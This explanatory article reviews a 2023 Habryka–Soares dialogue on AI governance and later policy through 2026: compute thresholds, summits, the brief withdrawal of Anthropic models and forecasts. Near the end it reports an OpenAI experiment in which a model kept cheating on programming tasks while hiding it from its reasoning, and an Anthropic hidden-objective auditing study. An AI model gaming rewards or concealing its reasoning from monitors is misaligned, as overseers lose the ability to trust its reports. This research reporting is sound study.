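# Oliver Habryka and Nate Soares on how much hope to take from the AI governance moves of late 2023

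## The dialogue, the events behind it and how far each man changed his mind

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka and Nate Soares published *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a written conversation about whether governments' new interest in artificial intelligence was grounds for hope. To "update" is to change how likely one thinks something is after new evidence. The evidence was a few weeks of unusual government activity, chiefly an executive order on AI from President Joe Biden and an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Both men thought humanity was unlikely to get through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a catastrophe, and they discussed whether these events improved the odds. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

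The conversation appeared on LessWrong, a web forum that Habryka runs and that has hosted much of the argument about AI risk since 2009. Soares had led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, since 2015. MIRI is known for the view that AGI built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for that view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

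They held the conversation by typing messages to each other, sometimes both at once, and resumed it a few days after breaking off. They kept parts of it private. One cut comes just after Soares has argued that newcomers to the field were unlikely to produce the insights that would change the situation, so a reader cannot know whether Habryka had a fuller answer. The numbers are quick guesses. Habryka said that his models of how regulation develops were not very robust, and Soares introduced his main figure with "i dunno". Soares spent most of the exchange judging Habryka's hopes and little of it setting out any of his own. In the comments, a reader called Akash asked for a description of the steps by which things would go well, supposing that they did.

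### What governments had done

Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies to write guidance and reports. Its hardest provision obliged companies to tell the government about any training run above a set amount of computing, and to share the results of their safety tests. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

On 1 and 2 November the British government, under the prime minister Rishi Sunak, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm, and they promised research and further meetings, but they accepted no limits on what anyone could build. Around the same time Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a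 government body for testing advanced models. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

In the published text, Habryka and Soares discuss the summit, Sunak's speeches and the order, and Habryka alludes to the institutes when he mentions governments setting up "a lot of measurement institutions". Neither man names the Declaration. It probably would not have changed their views much, since both were looking for a commitment that required somebody to give something up.

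### Where the two men agreed

Habryka wrote that "nothing actually concrete has happened". He did not expect the AI companies to slow down in the following year, though he could see the proposals changing what they did in two or three years. Soares thought a serious response would reverse the burden of proof, so that people would say what could justify scaling up at all rather than when they would pause. He complained that Sunak had treated the worst outcomes as extreme and improbable in his opening speech and had left them out of his closing one.

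Soares compared the governance moves of late 2023 to the Uranium Committee, which President Roosevelt set up in 1939 to look into nuclear fission. The committee was slow and achieved little, but the Manhattan Project followed. Soares took limited hope from the fact that bumbling committees sometimes turn into effective programmes. But he added that if governments listened to their scientists only as well as the US government had listened to the bomb's designers, almost everything of value would be lost anyway.

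Both had also seen such excitement go wrong. Habryka recalled how pleased people had been when Elon Musk began to worry about AGI around 2015. Musk then helped to found OpenAI, and Habryka came to see the episode as a bad surprise. He felt the same about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a large funder of work on AI risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on the second day of the Bletchley summit. Because of these memories, Habryka kept asking whether the governance moves might turn out to be "smoke and mirrors".

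Habryka also worried about what would happen to the field's vocabulary. He thought that over the previous six months it had become easier to explain the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. But he expected that gain to reverse as governments and prestigious universities moved in, because more people would use the terms to associate themselves with the subject or to steer it, and fewer to describe it. The videos from the summit alarmed him. He saw people forming a coalition with a party line, in which to disagree was to "break the peace". He wanted to keep his distance for the sake of his own sanity, though he allowed that any large-scale coordination might have to go through such a stage. Soares agreed about the label "AI safety" and said he could lament the death of the word "alignment" as well. He was torn between seeing the events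 as a step towards the world waking up and seeing them as "just earth derping but now with more of our vocabulary on its lips".

### Ten years on the table, and a doubling of almost nothing

The two men agree on so much that they differ less than the tone of the exchange suggests. The amount of attention had surprised Habryka. He had not expected the danger from AGI to become a major topic in a presidential debate, but now thought it somewhat likely. (It did not happen in 2024. In the September debate with Trump, Kamala Harris raised AI as a race that America had to win.) Habryka felt "a lot more optimistic" than nine months before, and said he now saw "10 years on the table" that he had not really seen earlier.

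Part of the increase in hope that Habryka reported was a recovery from a low point. He was comparing his outlook with nine months earlier, in February 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT and the fall of FTX. He remarked that he had been more hopeful a full year before the dialogue than he was at the time of it.

Without much regulation, Habryka put the middle of his range for AGI's arrival about ten years away, with roughly a 25% chance that it would take twenty. He thought governments might add another decade without ever understanding the problem, by burdening AI and chip-making as they burden most other industries. He quoted the essayist Scott Alexander's joke that a society designed "for excellence at strangling innovation" had finally met the problem it was made for. Habryka's ideas for using the extra decade were mostly about making people smarter before anyone builds AGI.

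Soares accepted that governments had done more than he had predicted. He said this had roughly doubled the odds of success, "from ~0% to ~0%".

This sounds like a joke, but the arithmetic is correct. New evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how likely the evidence was if the claim is true, divided by how likely it was if the claim is false. A factor of two therefore means that the government response of 2023 was twice as likely in a world that survives as in one that does not. How much doubling the odds raises the probability of survival depends on what that probability was before.

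| Starting odds of success | Chance before | Chance after one doubling | Doublings needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 10 |
| 1:100 | 1% | 2% | between 6 and 7 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 33% | 2 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 67% | 0 |

Plotting the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds gives an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, on which each doubling of the odds is a step of the same length to the right. Soares called it the logistic success curve and said that the world had moved "up a notch" on it. The slope is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. The same small step to the right therefore raises the chance of success about 250 times as much at 50% as at 0.1%.

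Habryka did not dispute any of this. He said that his own updates were "on a log scale", meaning that the probability had changed little in absolute terms, and later he granted that "we are at the bottom of some logistic success curve". But he argued that ten doublings of the odds have to begin with a first one, and he doubted that anyone would find much better opportunities to improve the odds than the ones now appearing. That can be a good reason to choose this work even when the total probability stays tiny, provided that further doublings are available. Soares doubted that they were. His near-zero estimate rested mostly on how much else he thought would still have to go right, and not on a confident forecast that governments would fail to act, since he would have been only "a little but not terribly surprised" if they came to take the matter seriously by his own standards within three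 years.

### Whether the update was too small

Several people thought at the time that the pessimists were too easy on themselves about what they had got wrong. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, argued in November 2023 that the regulatory response had refuted a premise behind much of the pessimism, that humanity would pay no attention until it was too late. Governments had produced these policies while AI still had a tiny effect on the world, and he expected much stricter ones as the effect grew. He did not say that the existing measures were enough, but he concluded that people worried about AI should reassess which parts of the problem society would solve without them. He was particularly doubtful about campaigns that only raise awareness.

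One objection was that these measures had taken hard work by people from the AI safety community, and that the lesson was to do more of it. The evidence for this is mixed. China had regulated recommendation algorithms, and the EU had drafted its AI Act, before fears of extinction were widespread in either place, which suggests a general willingness to regulate AI. But the parts of Biden's order that dealt with catastrophic risk do look like the work of people who worried about it. If those parts depended on a fairly small group of advocates, they are weaker evidence of what governments would do on their own, which is what Barnett wanted to infer.

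Another reply came closer to Soares's position. This critic found the moves slightly encouraging because they made it a little more likely that governments would one day agree to halt AI development. But engineers who run dangerous projects can normally explain how their systems work and predict what they will do, the critic argued, and nobody could do that for advanced AI. Until somebody could, little short of a halt would reduce the critic's alarm. On this view, the two camps disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks it is fairly easy needs only a moderately attentive government, which seemed to be on its way in 2023. Speeches and testing institutes are only faint evidence that a government will take the drastic action needed if alignment is very hard.

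This reply does not answer a criticism from a LessWrong commenter who worked at OpenAI. The commenter wrote that the "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT, in ways that others had pointed out beforehand, and that they should change their views more in response to the mistake. In the commenter's view, it should also lower their trust in the kind of reasoning that produced it: detailed private models of how the world works, the expectation of a very sudden take-off in AI abilities, and perhaps the high estimates of doom themselves.

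Soares said that most of his hope came from the possibility that the world is unlike his picture of it "in some deep way such that all my errors are correlated". A person who makes many independent mistakes will be too gloomy on some points and too cheerful on others, but if all the gloomy conclusions rest on one false premise, they could all be wrong at once. Soares said that this was still his main source of hope, and he then applied the doubling only within the hypothesis that he basically understands what is going on.

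Invented numbers illustrate how much that choice matters. Suppose Soares gives a 5% chance to being deeply wrong, and a good outcome has a 50% chance if he is and a 0.1% chance if he isn't. The total chance of a good outcome is then about 2.6%, nearly all of it from the possibility of deep error. Doubling the 0.1% raises the total to about 2.7%. If the surprise about governments also raises the chance of deep error from 5% to 6%, the total rises to about 3.2%, and that one-point increase adds roughly five times as much as the doubling did. If an update was warranted in 2023, most of it would have come from a higher chance of deep error.

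Soares said it would be unfair to his past self to claim that he had expected no government attention at all, since the possibilities he had considered included total neglect, a Uranium Committee that leads nowhere, and governments racing one another to build AGI. An outcome within that range is weaker evidence against his model than one outside it. But he conceded that there had been more lip service than he predicted, and he gave no reason for not raising his estimate of the chance that his model was deeply wrong. He probably should have raised it, though the right increase may well have been small, because one missed forecast about speeches is weak evidence of a deep mistake.

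At least one former pessimist publicly made roughly this adjustment. Replying to the OpenAI employee, a commenter who had been gloomy about policy from about 2018 to 2021 admitted to having been wrong that no development short of disaster would alarm many people. The commenter resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's pronouncements about how the world works when no clear model supported them, but still thought that the right level of pessimism remained to be seen and that governments might do something catastrophically counterproductive.

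Three years later, the people in this circle were arguing about a global pause in AI development as a strategy. Alexander, whose joke Habryka had quoted, was one of the main disputants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes his position in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander holds that a global pause is the best plan and worth trying for, but that it probably won't happen and a large share of the good outcomes lie in worlds without one. He therefore objects to a policy he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", under which companies and countries should stop building whether or not their rivals do. He thinks it would ruin the chances of a good outcome in worlds without a pause. Mowshowitz rejects that conclusion but agrees that a pause is unlikely, and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

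The log scale is not enough to settle a dispute of that sort. Suppose a campaign doubles the odds of a pause but lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point in the worlds where no pause comes. If the odds of a pause began at 1:1000, the campaign does harm, since the added chance of a pause raises the chance of survival by a tenth of a point at most. If they began at 1:9, the campaign raises the chance of a pause from 10% to 18% and is very likely worthwhile, so long as a pause would really help. The starting odds hardly matter for Soares, because someone who gives the worlds without a pause roughly no chance of survival has almost nothing to lose by the campaign. Mowshowitz lists the belief that alignment is "highly doomed" among the main arguments for stopping alone.

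## Whether government attention turns into binding limits on AI

Habryka's extra decade could come from ordinary permits, reviews and lawsuits, even if no government came to fear AGI. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* he called chipmaking a massive outlier, because chips keep getting better and cheaper while many other things get harder and more expensive to make. These obstacles might end that exception and slow AI as well. The people behind them could be worried about jobs or privacy, or simply dislike technology companies.

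Soares said he would not be shocked if a pause came about in this accidental way, but he was not very hopeful, mostly because of how regulation has gone in other fields.

### From paperwork to a ban

Soares thought that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) need decades, and sometimes a disaster or two, to get from demanding paperwork to making something effectively illegal. American drug law fits this well. The first federal act, in 1906, dealt mostly with purity and labels. Federal law began requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people. It began requiring them to show that a drug worked in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Nuclear power, Soares's other example, fits less well. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years, but this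 pause began in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and rising costs were a major reason for it.

Habryka accepted the general pattern, but he did not think the AI policies of 2023 looked like the start of a decades-long process. If strict rules came at all, he expected them fairly soon.

Soares also doubted that governments regulate most strictly where the danger is greatest. They regulate drugs very strictly but do much less about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus or bacterium more infectious or deadly to study it. He compared hoping that regulation will accidentally limit AGI to hoping that the FDA will close biology laboratories because they resemble drug companies. Habryka replied that regulation must still slow gain-of-function research a good deal, since he knew of no very large organization doing much of it. American policy offers some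 support for both views. The government stopped funding some of this research from 2014 to 2017, and in May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for the dangerous kind. But both measures concerned federal funding, and the second came five years after the start of a pandemic that many people blame on a laboratory.

Soares found it plausible that paperwork would slow AI somewhat, perhaps because only large companies could cope with it. But he said the falling cost of computing would keep letting newcomers in. Both thought the most likely route to a real ban was for officials to reinterpret clumsy rules after something bad happened.

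### A line drawn in computing operations

A rule can also fail because of where it sets its threshold. Biden's order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set a compute threshold for reporting of 10²⁶ computing operations. Soares thought such a rule could fail if someone had another insight as important as the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models. Developers would then get the same abilities from much less computing, and newcomers could work below the threshold.

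Habryka replied that rules based on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, would in many cases still cover models built after such an insight. Soares agreed that these rules are "somewhat more robust".

The three years since then support Soares's objection to compute thresholds. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer needs about a sixth as many operations for the same result. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 5 × 10²³ three years later, a reduction by a factor of 6³, or 216. Such estimates are uncertain, so the table also gives the result for a threefold yearly gain.

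| Years after the government sets the line | Operations that match a 10²⁶ run, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²² |

Cheaper computing adds to this. At the sixfold rate, the price of matching a given model would fall about 630-fold in three years if each operation also cost 30% less every year.

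Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic would not have had to report those training runs even if Biden's reporting rule had survived. Soares had pictured one big insight that would let newcomers enter the field with training runs below the rule's threshold. In Kaplan's account, a leading company trained models below it, and improvements in algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

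A government could lower its threshold every year only for a short time before the rule covered many small companies and university groups. At the sixfold rate, the threshold after five years would be about a twenty-fifth of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. An analysis in Tech Policy Press therefore treats computing as a way to screen for risk, not as a definition of it. Regulators can measure computing and can know the amount before training starts. But developers can arrange their work to stay below the threshold, and further training that uses little computing can change what a finished model can do. The analysis recommends combining any threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and the authority to update the criteria. EU law already does some of this. Its main threshold for the most capable general-purpose models is 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission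 can also designate a model that falls below it.

Capability evaluations can test a model only after somebody has built it, a weakness that matters more the worse one expects things to get. They also leave open what happens after the test, a question Soares raised in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, published on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. He considered evaluations harmless at worst and valuable mainly because they might show sooner that a shutdown was necessary.

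### The Uranium Committee, and what "serious" means

A better threshold is only useful if a government is willing to enforce it. Soares used the Uranium Committee as an example of how a government might become willing. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, ran the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of the agency that housed the American AI safety institute. The committee's first grant was $6,000. In the summer of 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, and Briggs locked their report in his safe. Other officials then took over. Roosevelt approved a full programme that October, and the army set up the Manhattan Project in 1942.

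The example shows only that a government can go from a useless committee to an enormous effort in about three years. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people remember this committee for what followed it and forget the ones that led nowhere. A bigger problem with the comparison is that American leaders became serious because they learned that the weapon would work and feared that Germany would build it first. Learning that AGI would work and fearing that a rival would build it first would give governments reasons to race rather than limit AI.

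Soares also said that he reserved the right to see several levels of seriousness above whatever governments reached. This could become a way of never being wrong, but the MIRI essay contains a list that makes it possible to check. Soares asked governments to:

1. set compute thresholds for AI companies and, more generally, capability thresholds;
2. centralize and monitor chips;
3. halt the development of better chips indefinitely;
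4. set up independent assessments of risk;
5. have a well-developed plan for what to do "when we get to the brink".

Even these were only steps towards what he wanted, an indefinite pause on progress towards AGI.

### What governments did next

International meetings continued but focused less on AI's dangers. At Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next summit, held in Paris that February, was called the AI Action Summit and focused more on investment. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced nearly €110 billion in private investment, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Fifty-eight countries signed a declaration of general principles, but Britain and the United States refused to sign.

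Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that its standards would no longer limit innovators. (In October 2026, "Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in its name.) Habryka had been afraid that governments would make the word "safety" meaningless, but these two removed it from the institutes' names.

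The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but an amendment has since postponed its most demanding rules, which cover high-risk systems such as those for hiring or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models remain. Under them, the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and run its own evaluations, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. These rules are probably the closest any of these governments has come to a binding limit on AI, though they require developers to assess and reduce risk and don't prohibit any level of capability.

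American policy changed direction in 2026 because of hacking. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at it. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order under which the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

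Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the whole public lost access. Officials cited a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which Amazon had reported to them. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026), the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix some code, and two models still on sale easily identified the weaknesses it found. The administration wanted Anthropic to block the jailbreak before Fable returned. Mowshowitz thought this was impossible because a model that can write secure code can also recognize insecure code. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold.

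Anthropic's models came back on 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It was waiting for permission to release the model more widely, which it received by 8 July. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. He considers the rules Biden's order placed on companies small by comparison.

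This is the best evidence so far on how fast paperwork can lead to a ban. The government forced a withdrawal ten days after disclaiming any licence, which is much closer to Habryka's guess than to Soares's decades. The stated reason was hacking, not AGI, so the case also fits Habryka's idea that people can block AI without understanding the main danger. But the ban lasted 19 days, and Habryka's extra decade would need something that lasts much longer. The ban also kept the public from two finished models without limiting the training of the next ones. Drug regulation is slow because a permanent agency must approve each new drug under a statute, whereas the controls of June 2026 depended on a few officials in an administration that also wanted American companies to move fast.

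The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after a run of alarming safety failures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" and praised for its "tremendous self-policing". The pact provides for four layers of controls and auditing but refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was "a start".

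Under deadlines that the six signatories agreed to on 3 December, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### The five requests in December 2026

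Governments have gone furthest on thresholds. The EU has one for computing power, and the United States has one for hacking ability. The American threshold is the kind of rule Habryka had hoped for, though it is secret and covers only one danger. A developer whose model crosses either threshold faces more scrutiny but does not have to stop, so the request is at most half met.

The United States controls exports of advanced chips, mainly to keep them from China. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported that the administration's July 2025 AI plan called for stricter enforcement of those controls. Export controls help somewhat with monitoring, because officials learn who is buying. But officials do not learn from them what anyone does with the chips in an American data centre, and Soares wanted governments to know about every project.

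Policy on better chips has gone the opposite way. Along with the July 2025 plan, Trump issued orders to speed up data centre construction and promote exports of American AI technology, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, sat next to the president at the signing of the Accord.

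The auditors have a different job from the independent risk assessment that Soares requested. He wanted a panel of actuaries, the specialists who price risks for insurers, to estimate how much danger each company creates. A government would use the estimate to decide whether the company may continue. In theory, he added, the company should pay a premium to everyone it puts at risk. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, a month before its own minimum standards are due. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the planned controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That is sensible to check after a year of hacking incidents, but it is a much narrower question than how likely a catastrophe is. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the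 companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

No government has published a plan for the brink Soares had in mind, where the leading companies find that they cannot proceed safely and smaller groups are not far behind them. The American framework does not deal with this situation. Its text is still unpublished, as Conner complained in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. That omission leaves the administration without a clear answer to the advanced open models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In June 2026 the government had a small rehearsal for the brink, and it went badly. The government stopped one company, left models with comparable hacking skills on sale elsewhere, and had no agreed procedure for deciding when the stopped models could return.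 Two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts to put such powers into law.

### How the forecasts did

Soares would have been only a little surprised if governments had become serious about AI within three years. Those years have passed, and by his own list governments did not become serious. This is weak evidence about his judgement, because he never said that they would. If "a little surprised" means he gave it a 20% chance, then he thought the actual outcome was 80% likely. A gloomier person who gave it a 5% chance would have thought the actual outcome 95% likely, so the evidence favours the gloomier person by a factor of only about 1.2.

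Habryka's guess that the proposals of 2023 might change what companies did in two or three years is harder to judge. Companies did change their behaviour in the summer of 2026, so he was right that government pressure would affect them within that time. He was probably wrong about which measures would do it, because the pressure came from the president who had long since revoked Biden's order.

Habryka's forecast about a presidential debate did not come true in 2024, but he had not named a year, and the next debates are due in 2028. The forecast looks more likely to come true now than it did after the 2024 election. In September 2026, in the week of the Accord, reporters obtained the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

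## Whether ten more years would be put to good use

A slowdown helps only if somebody uses the extra time well. Habryka admitted in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* that he was not "totally confident" what he would do with that time.

He was hopeful anyway. An extra decade would move the middle of his range for AGI from about 2033 to about 2043. Because the danger had become much easier to explain, he expected many more people to do useful work on it in the next ten years than in the last ten. He and his friends had tried to solve the problem without much success, and he wanted to "give the rest of humanity a shot", since one of the newcomers might see something they had missed.

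Soares asked whether any alignment project then under way would succeed at roughly its current funding. Habryka named none and answered that more people would come.

### Three to five decades of work

Soares had spent ten years in the field and was "not terribly impressed" with what ten years could do. He knew of no work that needed just one more decade to finish. The approaches he thought had a real chance would take three to five decades, and he worried that even this was wishful thinking. Ten years would be worth much more to him if they came with a mood shift, his term for a broad change in how the public or decision-makers see the danger. But he didn't expect such a shift until there was no time left.

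He still called an extra decade "well worth buying", which is consistent with the rest of his view. Suppose the work takes between 30 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, and AGI would otherwise arrive in 10. One extra decade would give researchers 20 years, which is never enough, while three would give them 40, which is enough half the time. One decade would then be valuable mainly because the estimate might be wrong or the mood might change.

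He also doubted that newcomers would help much. He thought people who became worried only now would mostly go into capability evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He pictured them at the American standards institute, working on ideas that the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, had thought of in its first afternoon. A commenter on the dialogue had the same worry, and hoped that ten years would allow "a proper science" to develop but doubted that a shortage of people was holding it back.

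Both men were largely right about the newcomers. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022, and that interpretability was one of the largest technical specialities. The newcomers' fields have produced results. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. But the researchers had planted that objective themselves, and being able to detect a bad goal does not tell anyone how to give a model a good one.

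An experiment at OpenAI the same month was less encouraging. Researchers penalized a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating on programming tasks, and it often went on cheating without mentioning it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes this danger and argues that it arises because training rewards behaviour, while engineers have no method for giving a system a particular goal or checking that the goal is there. MIRI calls the odds of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, "extraordinarily low" if somebody builds it in the next decade. MIRI is Soares's own institute, so its estimate isn't an independent check on his pessimism. The OpenAI result is better evidence, though it concerns only one training method.

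### Uploads and smarter people

Habryka placed some of his hope in alignment research and some in what the two men called game-board-flipping plans, actions that would change the whole strategic situation. He suggested speeding up mind uploading, making people smarter, and using AI to help people agree not to build more AI.

An upload is a working copy of a human mind run on a computer. If people could upload a few careful researchers and run them at high speed, they would have very capable minds that start with human values. Habryka thought "neural activity distillation", which presumably meant training a model to reproduce recorded brain activity, might be easier than simulating a brain neuron by neuron.

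Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, draw a distinction that matters for this short cut. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. Brain recordings hold far more information than a diary, so distillation should do better. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch each electrical pulse, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

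Researchers have made faster progress on mapping how neurons connect. They have fully mapped adult fruit fly brains, which have about 140,000 neurons, and the cost of tracing each neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, tracing a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and tracing a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. These figures are probably too low, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

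Part of the fall in cost came from AI, which now does much of the tracing. This supports Habryka's hope that AI would speed up uploads. It also supports one of Soares's doubts, that AI would not speed up the parts of the work that take up most of the time. Recording living brains and finding out which biological details matter both require slow experiments. If AI made half of a 40-year project ten times faster, the project would still take 22 years.

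Cognitive enhancement, or raising human intelligence by genetic or other biological means, has a similar problem. A month after the dialogue, two LessWrong writers, GeneSmith and kman, proposed editing the genes of adults' brain cells. In 2026 kman called the proposal "very overly optimistic" in a discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The proposal would need big breakthroughs in editing and in getting the editing tools into the brain. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor made for his mutation, but the treatment targeted his liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain.

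Changing eggs, sperm or embryos looks more promising, and kman thinks this is quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The children would then need about twenty years to grow up. The total is around forty years, in the middle of Soares's range and well beyond Habryka's extra decade.

People also disagree about whether smarter humans would make AI safer. Soares and Yudkowsky think they would. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, suggests that people a step or two beyond Einstein might learn to notice when they were rationalizing, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. An *AI 2040* author was less sure, and asked what would happen if the enhanced children simply raced to superintelligence faster. Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent, after all. A critic replied that a much less intelligent humanity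 would never have noticed the danger from superintelligence. That is a fair point about whole populations, but a first generation of enhanced children would be a small minority. The *AI 2040* author thought that raising the whole world's intelligence that much would take at least 40 years.

### The shell game

Habryka was most interested in what people could do with AI that was fairly strong but not yet strong enough to kill them. Soares said that whenever someone asked him to imagine such an AI, he braced himself for a shell game. He expected them to assume at first that the AI was too weak to kill anyone, then to count on it for help that could only come from an AI that would already have killed them, without acknowledging the switch.

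Habryka agreed that people often do this and said he would try not to. But when he spoke of "systems that make me better and smarter", Soares objected that the phrase covered everything from paper to a friendly superintelligence. Habryka answered that he would struggle to say concretely even how the internet or Google Docs helps him reach his goals.

This is a reasonable answer to a demand for detail, because people who invent general tools rarely foresee their best uses. But it does not answer the shell-game objection, which is about the order in which abilities arrive. No version of Google Docs could kill its users, so nobody had to ask whether it would become useful before it became lethal. To answer the objection, Habryka needed a particular task, a reason to think that AI could do it while still safe, and enough time to finish it before AI became lethal.

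Later events partly support him. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, in 88 hours. Many people in 2023 would have expected an AI that could do this to be dangerous, but it has not killed anyone. Soares had allowed for this when he said that the order in which AI would gain abilities was hard to predict, which was one reason he kept faster uploads on his list of things worth trying.

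But Patel also argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because companies can test whether a new training method works without a theory of why. Brain experiments on living animals are not like that. Today's AI may therefore do more to bring dangerous AI closer than to speed up uploads. Unless someone deliberately slows AI research, the period in which AI is both useful and safe could be short.

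The shell-game objection is weaker against Habryka's ideas for coordination, since several need only modest AI. He imagined copies of an AI that would read rival companies' secrets, negotiate a slowdown and then shut down, so that neither side learned the other's secrets. He also hoped that AI could make politicians better informed and help people identify who tends to be right. Soares said these ideas had given him "no sparks of hope". He pointed out that like-minded people with good reasons to cooperate had met at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico and had failed to coordinate. He added that anyone could already be building polite, factual chatbots to improve arguments on Twitter, but hardly anyone was. His complaint was that people would not use the tools this way, and a more capable AI would not obviously change that.

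### How soon AGI looks now

Most prominent forecasts from late 2026 leave less time than Habryka thought he had. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

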